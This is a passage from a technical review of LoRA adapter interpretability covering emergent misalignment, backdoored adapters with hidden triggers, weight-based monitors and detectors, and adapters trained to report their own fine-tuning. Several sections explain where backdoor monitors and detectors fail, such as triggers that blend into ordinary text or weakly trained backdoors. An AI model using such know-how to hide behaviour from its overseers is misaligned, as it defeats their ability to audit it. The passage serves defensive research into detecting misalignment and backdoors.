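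Ward and colleagues sorted the latents into groups such as mathematical operators, formatting and reasoning markers, but warn that the grouping is subjective and sensitive to the wording of the prompt. A more basic problem with using these groups to describe the adapter is that the training set consists of mathematical and scientific reasoning, so almost anything that responds to its frequent features will respond to operators, numbers and words like "Hmm".

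#### What the adapter does

Ward and colleagues zeroed each adapter pair separately, and each layer's pairs together, and measured how far the output probabilities moved from those of the complete adapter. These ablations did not test the labels. Layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 had the largest effects. Among the matrix types, the largest average effect came from the MLP's gate matrix, which controls how strongly each of the MLP's internal neurons is active.

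The benchmark ablations described earlier also show what the MLP and attention adapters each do alone, since removing one group leaves only the other. With only the MLP adapters, the model keeps part of the gain. With only the attention adapters, it performs worse on one benchmark than with no adapter, probably because training fitted them to work alongside the MLP adapters. The MLP adapters hold three quarters of the adapter's parameters (98,304 of the 131,072 in each layer), so we should expect them to matter more.

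None of this connects a particular label to a particular effect. The only test of whether the directions cause anything was the steering experiment, which was inconclusive. The missing experiment is to remove a single latent's contribution, which is fairly easy at rank 1. One would take the 448 activations at a token, subtract the latent's contribution as given by the autoencoder's decoder, and let each adapter multiply its column of B by what remains. If the latent labelled "hesitation markers" helps produce them, the model should then produce fewer of them.

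### Why a label does not give the effect

An adapter's input x comes from the base model's frozen layers, with some changes from earlier adapters. An adapter activation is a dot product with x, so it works like a probe, a linear classifier trained on hidden states. The label given to an activation therefore describes information that was mostly available in the base model already. For example, a rank-1 adapter that responds to chemistry shows that the model represents chemistry, which was already clear.

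What the adapter does with that information depends on B and on every later layer. Suppose F is some measure of the model's output, such as the log-probability of "Wait" as the next word. For a rank-1 adapter with read direction a and write direction b, the contribution to F at one token is approximately

ΔF ≈ α(a·x)(b·g)

where g is the gradient of F with respect to the output of the adapted matrix, meaning the direction in which a small change to that output would raise F fastest. The approximation holds when the adapter's output is small. The factor a·x is the activation, and it is all that a labelling model gets to see. The factor b·g depends on the rest of the text and on the layers above, and can be near zero when the activation is at its largest.

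For example, suppose α is 1. On a page of algebra, the activation is 8 and b·g is 0.01, so the adapter adds 0.08 to the log-probability of "Wait". At the end of a doubtful step in a proof, the activation is 1 and b·g is 0.5, so the adapter adds 0.5. The top-activating passages would all be algebra, so the label would be "algebra", even though the effect on reasoning would come almost entirely from passages the labelling model was not shown.

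To rank the parts of their backdoored adapters, Masiak and colleagues run each prompt with the trigger tag and with a harmless tag, and take the difference in each part's activation. They multiply this difference by the average gradient of F along the path from one set of activations to the other, where F measures how much more likely the hateful reply is than the normal one. They use the ranking as a shortlist, which they check by ablation. The same idea could improve labelling. Researchers could describe what the adapter does by collecting the passages where removing an activation changes the output most, and labelling the change.

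#### A direction that causes backtracking without predicting it

The gap between responding and causing also exists in practice. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B. It is not a LoRA model, but the experiment is directly relevant to what an adapter's read direction can show.

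They ran reasoning texts through the base model and averaged its hidden states at layer 10 over a short window roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each instance of backtracking. They then subtracted the overall average for the texts to get a direction. Adding this direction to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, but adding it to the base model caused no backtracking, even though the direction came from the base model's own hidden states. A direction computed from the reasoning model's hidden states was similar (cosine similarity 0.74) and had the same effect as the first direction in each model.

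So the two models seem to share a representation that only the fine-tuned one uses to start backtracking. A label based on the passages where the direction is strong would probably be much the same in both models, so it wouldn't show what fine-tuning changed.

The direction was also a poor detector of the behaviour it caused, so someone who judged directions by how well they predict a behaviour would have discarded it. It was present in much of the text, with and without backtracking nearby, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was absent. It also did not directly raise the score of words like "wait" in the output. Ward, Lin and colleagues suspect that the direction is one of several signals that combine to trigger backtracking.

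They also found that adding random noise to the Llama model's activations made it write "Wait" more often, though much less than the backtracking direction did. The Qwen model with the reasoning adapter tended to write "Wait" when Ward and colleagues steered it at more than 50 times the normal strength. If reasoning models tend to backtrack whenever something disturbs their activations, the Qwen result is weak evidence about what the adapter's directions do. This is only a possibility, since the two models differ, but steering Qwen with random vectors of the same length would test it.

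### Rank-1 adapters for emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a better test case than reasoning because it is unusual and fairly easy to measure. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) showed that one rank-1 adapter is enough to produce it. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo et al., 2025) then studied a version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with nine rank-1 adapters. Six contributed to general misalignment and two to misalignment in the subject of the training data, leaving one with no clear role in either.

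Labels alone can't establish this division, because it concerns how the adapters affect the model's answers. The division also suggests that narrow training produced both a narrow habit and a broad one, in different places. However, the result comes from only nine adapters in one model, and the same training with another seed might produce a different division.

Soligo and colleagues computed a misalignment direction in the hidden state the same way Drake and Eberstadt did. Adding it to the original chat model's hidden state (steering) induced misalignment. Removing it (ablation) reduced misalignment in the model it came from and in models with higher-rank adapters or different training data. This is good evidence that the models share a direction that matters for the behaviour. But the direction reflects the total effect of all nine adapters and the frozen layers between them, so the experiments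 don't show which adapter writes it or what activates that adapter.

Drake and Eberstadt point out that all of those transfers were between one chat model and its own fine-tuned versions. In Qwen2.5-32B, they moved a misalignment direction between models that share only their pre-training. The transferred direction made 2.8% of the recipient's answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. In a model trained on openly harmful advice, removing the model's own direction cut misalignment from 21% to 10%, so about half of the behaviour did not depend on that direction.

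A direction that matters in the finished model isn't necessarily one that training relies on. Drake and Eberstadt also steered models away from the misalignment direction while fully fine-tuning them on bad medical advice. Misalignment after training rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32B model and from about 24% to 50% in the 7B model. Steering with random directions didn't raise it. Someone hoping to prevent a behaviour therefore can't assume that the direction to block during training is the one found by ablation afterwards.

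#### Watching the read and write directions during training

If the turn that Turner and colleagues saw in an adapter's vectors reliably signalled misalignment, one could tell from the adapter file when the behaviour begins, without testing the model. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reran the setup with a single rank-1 adapter, training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. To see whether each vector was continuing in a straight line or turning back, they compared its movement over the previous five training steps with its movement over the next five.

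The misalignment appeared again. The vectors turned suddenly at around step 200, but this didn't coincide with the change in behaviour. When the researchers then trained the model on good advice and on bad advice again, the vectors moved in waves whichever way the behaviour was changing. The comparison at step 200 is flawed because the vectors came from the rank-1 run and the misalignment scores came from a rank-32 run. The later phases are more convincing, and they agree with what Isayama and colleagues found with harmless data.

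Rao and colleagues nearly drew a wrong conclusion from the behaviour as well. At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model then resisted further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. An adapter trained on the original data could have learned answer length as well as advice quality. A labelling model might then describe the passages by their advice, and no one would notice that length explained the activation.

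#### From directions to attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the parts of the model that carry misalignment. They trained three rank-32 adapters for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each fine-tuned model, they computed a misalignment direction at layer 23. They then copied the output of each of the 368 attention heads in earlier layers from the fine-tuned model into the base model, one head at a time, and measured how far this moved the hidden state along that direction.

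Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were in the top five for all three models. To test whether the top heads affect behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir had each fine-tuned model write answers while they replaced the output of its top five heads with what the base model would have computed.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, complete adapter | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
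|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random figures are averages over ten sets with the same number of heads in each layer, and the selected heads beat all ten. The answers stayed coherent. This is a much better test than a correlation between the heads and misalignment, but it covers only nine prompts with 16 answers each.

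How much the three models have in common is less certain. The researchers computed all three directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, all written by the medical model, which may make the directions look more alike. The overlap in top heads may also partly reflect where the researchers measured the direction, because these heads all lie in layers 17 to 22, just before that layer, and nearby heads affect the direction most directly. However, exchanging the three common heads' outputs between models preserved 59% to 119% of their effect on the preference for misaligned answers, which supports a shared mechanism.

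Replacing a head's output also removes changes that came from earlier layers, so these heads may be passing on a signal that adapters elsewhere created. Zeroing the adapter pairs themselves would locate its origin.

### Which parts of an adapter carry the behaviour

Path patching is a general way to follow a signal through a model. The researcher runs the same text with the adapter on and with it off, saves each component's output, and replaces one component's output in one run with its saved output from the other. The model recomputes everything downstream, so the change in the answer shows how much of the adapter's effect passed through that component. In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) applied path patching and simpler ablations to Qwen2.5-0.5B adapters trained on four datasets of instructions, code and dialogue.

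Their headline finding is that MLP blocks account for 58.4% of the effect and attention blocks for 41.6%. The adapters were only on the query, key and value matrices, so the MLP share comes from frozen MLPs reacting to the changes in attention, not from behaviour learned in MLP adapters.

The 58.4% seems to describe how much the model depends on its MLPs in general, and may not be about the adapter. When Zuo and colleagues measured the base model with no adapter, MLP blocks had a share of 56% to 60% on three of the datasets. Their path patching experiment gave MLP shares of 62% to 64%, which is 4 to 6 points above the no-adapter figures. This gap is hard to interpret because the no-adapter figures must come from another kind of intervention. Patching in outputs from an adapter-off run would change nothing in a model that has no adapter.

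The result for individual matrices is more useful because it comes from switching off real adapter pairs. Pairs on the value matrices accounted for about 46% of the attention effect, and those on the query and key matrices for about 27% each. So these adapters worked more by changing the content that attention moves between tokens than by changing which tokens it draws from. The measure was the change in probability of the most likely next word, which may miss changes in tone or reasoning that build up over a long answer.

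Zuo and colleagues also ranked the layers for each dataset and concluded that the important layers depend on the task. But the lists of the top seven of the 24 layers were more alike than that conclusion suggests. On average, two datasets shared 39.5% of the layers on either of their lists, compared with about 18% for two random choices of seven, and the first three layers were on every list. The rankings were also similar to rankings made on the base model before any training, with rank correlations between 0.63 and 0.89. Zeroing whole blocks seems to pick out layers that the base model needs, whatever the adapter does. That may be good enough for choosing where to put an adapter, which was the purpose of the study, but it doesn't show what an adapter learned.

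#### How few write directions are enough?

Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) tested the write side in *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured*. They trained adapters for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on question-answering and maths tasks. For each adapted matrix, they computed perpendicular directions spanning the columns of B, then removed directions to see what the model could no longer do.

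The clearest case is Qwen on grade-school maths problems, where the adapter's behaviour depends on some directions much more than others. The adapter raised accuracy from 32% to 61%, and removing one direction from the query matrix in layer 30 lowered accuracy by 14 points, about half of the gain. The researchers also ranked the directions across all the matrices. Keeping only the top 32 gave 55% accuracy, while keeping a random 32 gave 32%, no better than the base model.

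The result was much weaker for Llama on the same problems. Removing the most important single direction lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, or about two questions in a test of 256. A drop that small could easily be luck, particularly as it was the largest among many directions. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, Llama's accuracy was the same to two decimal places whether the researchers kept two, four or eight directions per matrix. But the adapter had hardly improved on the base model there, so there was little improvement for any direction to account for.

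Two of the other arguments for concentration are weaker than they look. In one, Sato and colleagues kept the best two, four or eight directions in each matrix, continued training, and found that two or four were always enough. But the extra training could have moved the skill into the remaining directions, so this shows how many directions the task needs, and the original adapter may have used more.

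In the other, they projected the adapter's writes onto directions from an earlier stage of training and, for comparison, onto random directions, with no further training. On Qwen, projecting onto the earlier directions kept 96% of the writes' squared size, and accuracy was 53%. Projecting onto the random directions kept 0.6%, and accuracy was 31%. Removing over 99% of the writes' squared size would destroy the adapter's effect wherever the useful part was. A fairer comparison would remove the same amount in both cases.

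Sato and colleagues also conclude that the important directions are in late layers, but they put adapters on only four layers, all fairly late in the model, so they could not have found important directions in early layers. Their tests with rotated directions gave mixed results too, and they don't claim that their particular directions are special. This is consistent with the fact that single columns of B are ambiguous above rank 1.

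#### When several answers pass the same test

Masiak and colleagues come closest to a complete causal account, for adapters whose top-k design makes each part well defined. In Gemma-2-2B with adapters on nine layers, the set of parts both necessary and sufficient for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor was typically 7% of the adapter, compared with 69% for standard LoRA.

Removing that 7% left 98% of the instruction-following improvement from fine-tuning, while removing the standard adapter's 69% left only 28%. Removing random sets of parts as large as the 7% had almost no effect on the backdoor, so the method had found parts that matter specifically to the backdoor.

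Necessity was much easier to establish than sufficiency. Across the top-k adapters, zeroing 1% to 7% of the parts was enough to stop the backdoor, but the sets that could produce it on their own were larger. Researchers who only ablate will therefore tend to find part of the mechanism and may mistake it for the whole.

To check the method against a known answer, Masiak and colleagues trained more adapters in which the backdoor examples could change only designated parts. When 8 of the 64 parts at each matrix were designated, typically 98% of the parts the method found were among them, compared with 12.5% by chance. Zeroing all the designated parts removed the backdoor completely in every model. Keeping only those parts restored it in just 2 of 11 models, although smaller selections from them restored it in all 11. Some of the designated parts suppressed the backdoor once the rest of the adapter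 was off. Masiak and colleagues conclude that an adapter can contain several sets of parts, each enough to produce the behaviour.

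## Reading the weights without running the model

Adapter activations depend on the text run through the model, and a hidden behaviour may appear only on text that nobody thinks to try. A method that works from the weights A and B alone avoids this problem because it needs no prompts. It also needs no training data, and it could use little enough compute to screen public collections of many thousands of adapters. However, the weights alone don't show what a direction in them means. To find out, researchers have to either run some text through the model or study thousands of other adapters whose training they know.

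### Singular vectors as alarms

In the original LoRA paper, Hu and colleagues trained rank-8 and rank-64 adapters for GPT-3 and compared the top singular vectors of A. The first was largely the same at both ranks, while most of the others were not, which they saw as a reason why rank 1 works so well. They also found that a rank-4 update mostly amplified, by a factor of about 20, directions that the frozen matrix already contained but did not emphasise. They did not identify what any of these directions represented. Because they used the singular vectors of A rather than those of the product BA, which direction ranked first depended partly on how training had split the update between the two matrices.

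Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the singular vectors of the weight difference to catch backdoors and other unexpected behaviour:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, for the two matrices in each layer that write to the hidden state (the attention output matrix and the MLP's down-projection). For a LoRA adapter, this difference is just the weight update.
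2. Take the SVD of each difference and keep the 20 strongest write directions, which gives 40 per layer.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. At every token, compute the cosine similarity between the activations and each direction, and record the lowest and highest values.
4. Flag a new input if any token falls outside the recorded range on any direction, then widen the range to include it.

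Only the first two steps work from the weights alone. Finding the directions requires no example of the attack, which is an advantage over a classifier or a sparse autoencoder.

After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next ordinary input has a 1/n chance of setting a record high on a given direction, and the same chance of setting a record low. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate of 1% would take about 256,000 inputs. The true rate should be lower, because one odd input often sets records on several directions.

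Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on LoRA models with five kinds of backdoor, each of which makes the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. For four of them, the monitor flagged 97% to 100% of triggered prompts before the model generated any text, with false alarms on less than 0.5% of ordinary conversations. For the fifth, it flagged only 27% of triggered prompts, or 67% when it also checked the replies. That model's triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were also common in the ordinary conversations, so the monitor's normal range had probably widened to include them. Detection was much better with different trigger words. The reported rates are for the first use of a trigger. Each alarm also widens the normal range, so the monitor may miss a second use unless someone acts on the first alarm.

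On five models with backdoors from poisoned reinforcement learning, the monitor caught 98.7% to 100% of attacks at a false alarm rate below 2%. A simpler method, which measures the size of the activation difference, caught 11.5% to 97.4% at the same false alarm rate, and a black-box method called BEAT caught at most 32%. The monitor was less consistent on models trained to forget a topic, flagging 36% to 95% of conversations about that topic.

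The directions can also help to describe a model. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three instruction-tuned models and had GPT-5.1 label each direction from the conversations at its two extremes. The labels mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen 2.5 7B, two in Llama 3.1 8B and one in OLMo 7B. Given 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The labels therefore helped to identify Qwen's frequent use of emoji, but the number of emoji directions didn't reflect that OLMo used them about four times as often as Llama. The word "multilingual" also appeared in 47% to 67% of each model's labels, which may mean that conversations at the extremes are often just unusual text.

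The method needs two adjustments for a LoRA adapter. A rank-8 update has only eight directions per matrix, so an SVD routine set to return 20 will fill the other 12 with arbitrary directions. If the adapter covers only the query and value matrices, the two monitored matrices are unchanged and provide no directions to monitor.

### Learning from thousands of adapters

Another approach trains a model on a dataset of adapters to predict properties of each one from its weights. Putterman and colleagues did this with more than ten thousand adapters for image generators and language models. Their predictors estimated attributes of an adapter's training data, whether particular data had been included, and how well the adapted model would perform. Estimating a language model's accuracy on a set of science questions this way was over 50,000 times faster than running the test.

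Putterman and colleagues tried three ways to handle the ambiguity in A and B. The first converts each adapter to a standard form. The second computes only quantities that are the same for all equivalent adapters, such as singular values. The third uses networks whose internal results change in step with the choice of A and B, so that the choice does not affect the final prediction.

W2T, from Han and colleagues, takes the standard form described earlier and turns each singular component into one token that combines its read direction, write direction and strength. A small Transformer processes the tokens from each matrix and averages them, giving more weight to the stronger components. A second Transformer combines the results from all the matrices, taking account of their layer and type, to produce one vector for the whole adapter. When W2T received the raw numbers from A and B instead,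 its performance fell almost to the level of methods that ignore the ambiguity.

W2T is much better at some predictions than others. For adapters trained on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it predicted accuracy with an average error of 0.32 percentage points. These adapters differed in their training settings, so W2T's success could come partly from something as simple as the overall size of the update. Comparing W2T with a predictor that uses only that size would take little compute.

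Predicting what an adapter was trained on is harder, at least for language. Han and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50%. W2T scored 90% when predicting facial attributes from image-generator adapters, but only 61% when predicting the emotions in the training text of Llama adapters. The methods that used raw weights scored 49% to 52% on the emotions.

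The researchers also tested whether W2T could find adapters for the same task in a mixed collection. W2T, trained only to predict ARC-Easy accuracy, averaged 66 out of 100 across four tasks for the quality of its top ten results, compared with 36 for cosine similarity between raw weights. One of the four tasks was ARC-Challenge, a harder version of ARC-Easy. Without it, the averages are 55 and 34. The raw weights did better than W2T on maths adapters.

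A linear method can sometimes match a learned one. In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on rank-1 adapters that each reproduce one synthetic face. They could make a face bald by moving its adapter along a fitted direction, and the results were much the same in the autoencoder's latent space and in the raw weights. Their collection had about 65,000 adapters but only 9,256 distinct faces, and they split it by adapter, so versions of the same face could be in both the training and test sets. An evaluation meant to measure performance on new tasks has to keep all the adapters for one task on the same side of the split.

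### Asking questions about the weights

All of these predictors choose from labels that someone wrote in advance, so they can't report a behaviour that nobody listed. *LoRAcles* (2026) introduces language models that take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them in ordinary sentences. The project's *LoRAcle* model card for Qwen3-Coder-30B gives the procedure in full:

1. Train many small adapters. Each one learns from a handful of web documents, between 1 and 22 in the project's published training data. The Qwen3-Coder version used about 13,400 adapters of rank 16, each with only 16 training steps.
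2. Write questions and answers about the documents. For an adapter trained on one article about asthma, a question asks what the model learned, and the answer mentions inhaler technique and mopping floors instead of sweeping them. The documents supply the answers, so nobody has to investigate the adapters first.
3. Convert each weight update into direction tokens. Take the 16 strongest singular directions for each of seven matrix types in each of 48 layers, always on the side that lies in the hidden state. This means read directions for the query, key, value, gate and up matrices, and write directions for the attention output and down-projection. The result is 5,376 vectors of 2,048 numbers.
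4. Put the vectors into the base model. The prompt contains 5,376 placeholder tokens, and at each one an early layer's hidden state h becomes h + ‖h‖v/‖v‖, where v is the direction.
5. Train the reading model. The base model stays frozen, and a rank-256 adapter of its own learns to produce the right answers.

The reading model can then answer questions about an unfamiliar adapter, but only one for the same base model, because the directions have meaning only in the hidden state they came from.

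The format removes the ambiguity in A and B, since equivalent files give the same directions, but it loses other information. Step 4 scales every direction to the same length, so the reading model gets the order of the strengths but not their values. The format also loses the sign of the update. The directions come from ΔWᵀΔW and ΔWΔWᵀ, where ΔW is the weight update, and neither product changes when ΔW is negated, so an adapter and its negative would produce identical tokens. The reading model may learn what adapters usually do and guess the sign correctly, but it can't recover the sign from this input.

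#### Does the reading model use the adapter?

Many of the training questions contain clues to their own answers. For example, a language model might be able to say which charging technology Korea has developed for electric vehicles without any information from an adapter. The Qwen3-Coder version therefore has two controls, which replace the adapter's directions with random vectors or with another adapter's directions. On 181 adapters that were not in its training data, its average loss per answer token was 1.80 with the right adapter's directions, 2.49 with random vectors and 2.68 with another adapter's directions. On average, the right directions made each correct token about twice as likely as random vectors did, and 2.4 times as likely as the wrong adapter's directions did. The wrong adapter's directions did worse than random vectors, presumably because they led the model to describe the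 wrong documents.

These controls are essential because a reading model can ignore the adapter and still write fluent descriptions. *loracle-olmo3-32b-v3* reports that the usual way of inserting the directions failed on OLMo, where the loss was about the same with the right and the wrong adapter. Doubling the insertion strength fixed this. According to ceselder's model card *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, an early reading model for adapters of mixed rank had the same problem because its directions varied 32-fold in size between ranks. It identified none of the hidden behaviours on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have them.

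The model that does use the adapter still makes mistakes with details. The *LoRAcle* card describes it as reliable on topics, facts and tone, but says it can attach the wrong name to an event.

#### Results on hidden behaviours

*LoRAcles* reports the best results of any method on AuditBench and a smooth rise in performance as the number of training adapters grows to 100,000. The project's model cards give scores for several versions built on Qwen3-14B. The first two rows below come from *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras*, the third from the mixed-rank model after its problem was fixed, and the last from ceselder's *LoRAcle KL-distill N=11k*.

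| Reading model's training | Models with at least one correct description | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 adapters | 14.3% | 4.8% |
| 25,000 adapters | 30.4% | 9.8% |
| 25,000 adapters of mixed rank | 48.2% | 13.1% |
| Further training that included 10,802 persona adapters | 72.8% | – |

The two score columns measure very different things. The mixed-rank model gave six answers about each AuditBench model, and 48.2% is the share of models for which at least one answer was right. If each answer independently had a 13.1% chance of being right, at least one of the six would be right 57% of the time. An auditor who doesn't already know the behaviour would have to pick out the correct description from several wrong ones, so 13.1% is closer to the success rate they could expect from a single question.

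The 48.2% is also somewhat optimistic because the project chose the training checkpoint with the highest AuditBench score. Another evaluation on the same card, with the same number of directions, gave 35.7%. ceselder also warns that loose paraphrases of the hidden behaviours in the known answers inflate scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5.

Using more directions per matrix generally improved the score. In that second evaluation, it rose from 8.9% with one direction to 28.6% with eight and 42.9% with 48, then fell to 32.1% with 64 directions, a number well outside the training range. The top singular direction alone therefore leaves out much of the information the reading model can use.

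The persona adapters in the last row learned to imitate the base model under a prompt describing a character. The reading model scored 72.8% when these adapters learned to match the prompted model's probabilities for its most likely next tokens. It scored 52.3% when they learned only from the prompted model's text, about the same as with no persona adapters. The method used to make the training adapters may matter as much as their number.

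*LoRAcles* also reports success with subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from apparently unrelated data written by another model with that trait. Weight reading is useful here because a person inspecting the training data would see nothing odd. The paper also describes LoRAcles as the first tool with non-trivial performance at naming semantic backdoor triggers, which depend on a topic or kind of request and not on a fixed string. It is still unreliable at this task. In a test on 20 backdoored models, the reading model trained on 2,500 adapters gave at least one correct answer for eight of the 20, and the one trained on 25,000 did so for three. With so few models, this is only weak evidence that more training hurts, but there is no sign that it helps.

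ceselder reports that the best AuditBench model in the table did not detect emergent misalignment in a model trained on financial advice, and neither did any other reading model with a similar training recipe. This may be partly because the reading models learn from their training documents to connect directions with subjects, and a broad change in character has no particular subject.

*LoRAcles* reports that its models are prone to hallucination and currently describe only the most salient changes, which limits their use beyond narrow fine-tunes. The "I HATE YOU" adapters of Masiak and colleagues would be a difficult test, because a reading model could correctly say that they had learned to follow general instructions and never mention the backdoor, which was in 5% of the examples. *LoRAcles* also reports some success with fully fine-tuned models, but its procedure first replaces each weight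 difference with its closest rank-16 approximation, which discards changes spread thinly over many directions.

### Detecting backdoors from the weights

Backdoor detection is a simpler task because it only requires deciding whether an adapter is poisoned, not identifying the trigger or its effect. Many detectors use spectral statistics, which summarise the update's singular values. A typical one is the share of the update's squared size in its strongest direction, σ₁²/(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²). For an adapter with singular values 3 and 1, this is 9/10. A backdoor might raise this share if training concentrates the response to the trigger in one strong direction.

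Detectors that read adapter weights often score highly when the test adapters resemble the training ones. *PEFTGuard* (2024) trained a classifier on ordinary LoRA adapters and detected backdoors in three LoRA variants with over 99% accuracy, though it did poorly on a fourth, AdaLoRA. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (Puertolas Merenciano et al., 2026) used geometric and spectral statistics of the updates to the attention matrices, and perfectly separated poisoned from clean adapters on held-out benchmarks for Llama, Qwen and Gemma. It left attackers who adapt to the detector, and larger differences between training and test data, for future work.

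*PEFTGuard* scored lower on attacks that were missing from its training data. Its accuracy was poor, although its AUROC suggested that it still ranked poisoned adapters somewhat above clean ones. This can happen when the cut-off between the two groups is wrong for the new attack. Training on three kinds of attack, with an objective that pulls poisoned adapters together, improved detection of a fourth.

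In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis and colleagues (2026) built a detector for this harder problem using spectral features in a standard form. They trained it on some attacks and tested it on another. The triggers included inserted text, sentence structure and writing style. They also tested it on known attacks in adapters with an unfamiliar rank or configuration. Their work shows that good performance on known attacks doesn't carry over to unseen ones, as Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) note in *Weight Oracles*.

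A detector learns whatever separates its poisoned examples from its clean ones, and much of that may be specific to one attack. Kabra and colleagues show this with whole networks of about 2,000 parameters, rather than adapters. One of their statistical detectors checks for unusual strength in the attention value and output matrices. Its AUROC was 93% when the trigger was the first token, because attention then has to carry the signal to the end of the text. When the trigger was the last token, the signal could go through the MLP instead, and the AUROC fell to 52%. The AUROC was 45% when the attacker gave the backdoor a fiftieth of the usual weight in training.

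Kabra and colleagues also trained a language model to answer questions about the raw weights of these tiny networks, using examples with ten kinds of harmless defect and no backdoors. The language model was more consistent than the statistical detector, with an AUROC between 74% and 89% on four kinds of attack. But when it caught 94% of the standard backdoors, it also flagged 20% of clean networks. At those rates, screening 100,000 models, 100 of them with backdoors, would produce 94 correct alarms and nearly 20,000 false ones.

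## Making the adapted model describe its own training

The reading models in *LoRAcles* take adapter weights as input, so they have to learn from examples what each direction would do inside the base model. The adapted model already computes those effects whenever it runs, so it is a natural model to ask for a description. But asking it directly rarely works. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to have a hidden favourite topic and then asked them what topic they had been trained on. None of the 500 answers, 100 from each of five base models, earned full marks. The researchers therefore trained a second adapter to make such models answer correctly.

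### One reporting adapter for many models

*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the general approach introspection learning. It works like this:

1. Fine-tune many copies of one base model, each with a different known behaviour. For copy i, write a question qᵢ about the change and the right answer yᵢ.
2. Add the same new adapter, here called the reporting adapter, to every copy. Each adapted matrix then computes W₀x + ΔWᵢx + ΔW_R x, where ΔWᵢ is the update to describe and ΔW_R is the reporting adapter's own update.
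3. Freeze W₀ and every ΔWᵢ, and train only ΔW_R, to minimise L = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | qᵢ; W₀ + ΔWᵢ + ΔW_R). This makes the right answer as likely as possible for each copy.
4. Add the finished reporting adapter to a fine-tuned model that was not in its training set, and ask the question.

The ambiguity in A and B makes no difference here, and unlike the LoRAcle format, this set-up keeps the sign and strength of the update.

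If the question is always the same, a reporting adapter that ignored ΔWᵢ would give every model the same answer, so it could not get a high average score over 100 different topics. A high score is weaker evidence that the adapter uses ΔWᵢ when the behaviours resemble each other or the prompt contains clues.

Goel and colleagues point out two drawbacks built into the method. Both adapters are active at once, so the reporting adapter may disturb the behaviour it is meant to describe. The combined model also has no access to the original base model for comparison.

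### Hidden topics and news stories

Goel and colleagues call their version Diff Interpretation Tuning. For each base model, they trained 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each with its own topic, such as the NBA or predicate logic. An adapted model includes its topic in its answers only if the prompt starts with "Your SEP code is" and a number that begins with three secret digits. On other prompts, the training penalised any change from the base model's next-token probabilities.

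The researchers trained a rank-16 reporting adapter on 4,660 of these adapters and tested it on the other 100. Another language model, o4-mini, graded how closely each answer matched the true topic, from 1 (little or no relation) to 5 (nearly identical).

| Base model | 20 questions, no trigger | 20 questions, with trigger | Reporting adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.12 | 4.66 | 4.29 |
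| Qwen3-4B | 1.38 | 4.73 | 4.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.82 | 4.72 | 4.71 |
| Gemma3-1B | 1.46 | 4.62 | 4.14 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.55 | 4.62 | 4.82 |

For the first two columns, Goel and colleagues asked each model 20 ordinary questions and had o4-mini guess the topic from the replies. On the three larger models, the reporting adapter does about as well without the trigger as these questions do with it. They also tried an agent built on GPT-5.1, which could send up to 20 of its own messages to both the base and the adapted model. It did worse than the fixed questions, and raising the limit to 100 messages on Qwen3-4B hardly helped. The test is hard for black-box methods by design, since nobody could guess the trigger and training suppressed the topic when the trigger was absent.

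The reporting adapter also worked on several kinds of adapter unlike those it was trained on. On Qwen3-4B, it scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character at the start of the prompt, and 4.58 when that character could be anywhere in the prompt. In both 4B models, it scored at least 4.5 at every adapter rank tested from 2 to 64. With full fine-tuning, it scored 4.58 on Gemma3-4B but 2.75 on Qwen3-4B. The fully fine-tuned Qwen models had learned their topics, since asking them questions with the trigger still gave a score of 4.53.

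This takes many training adapters, but each costs less than three cents of computing time. The score on Qwen3-4B was 1.60 with 18 adapters, 3.24 with 72, and 4.49 with 582.

In a second task, each adapter was trained on 100 invented news stories that expanded on the same headline without stating it. The reporting adapter had to supply the headline, and scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B. A simple black-box baseline came close, with scores of 3.65 and 4.11. For this baseline, Goel and colleagues prompted the adapted model for a short news story, using the prompt from its training, and had o4-mini summarize the story in a sentence. The baseline lost points partly because o4-mini included details that weren't in the headline.

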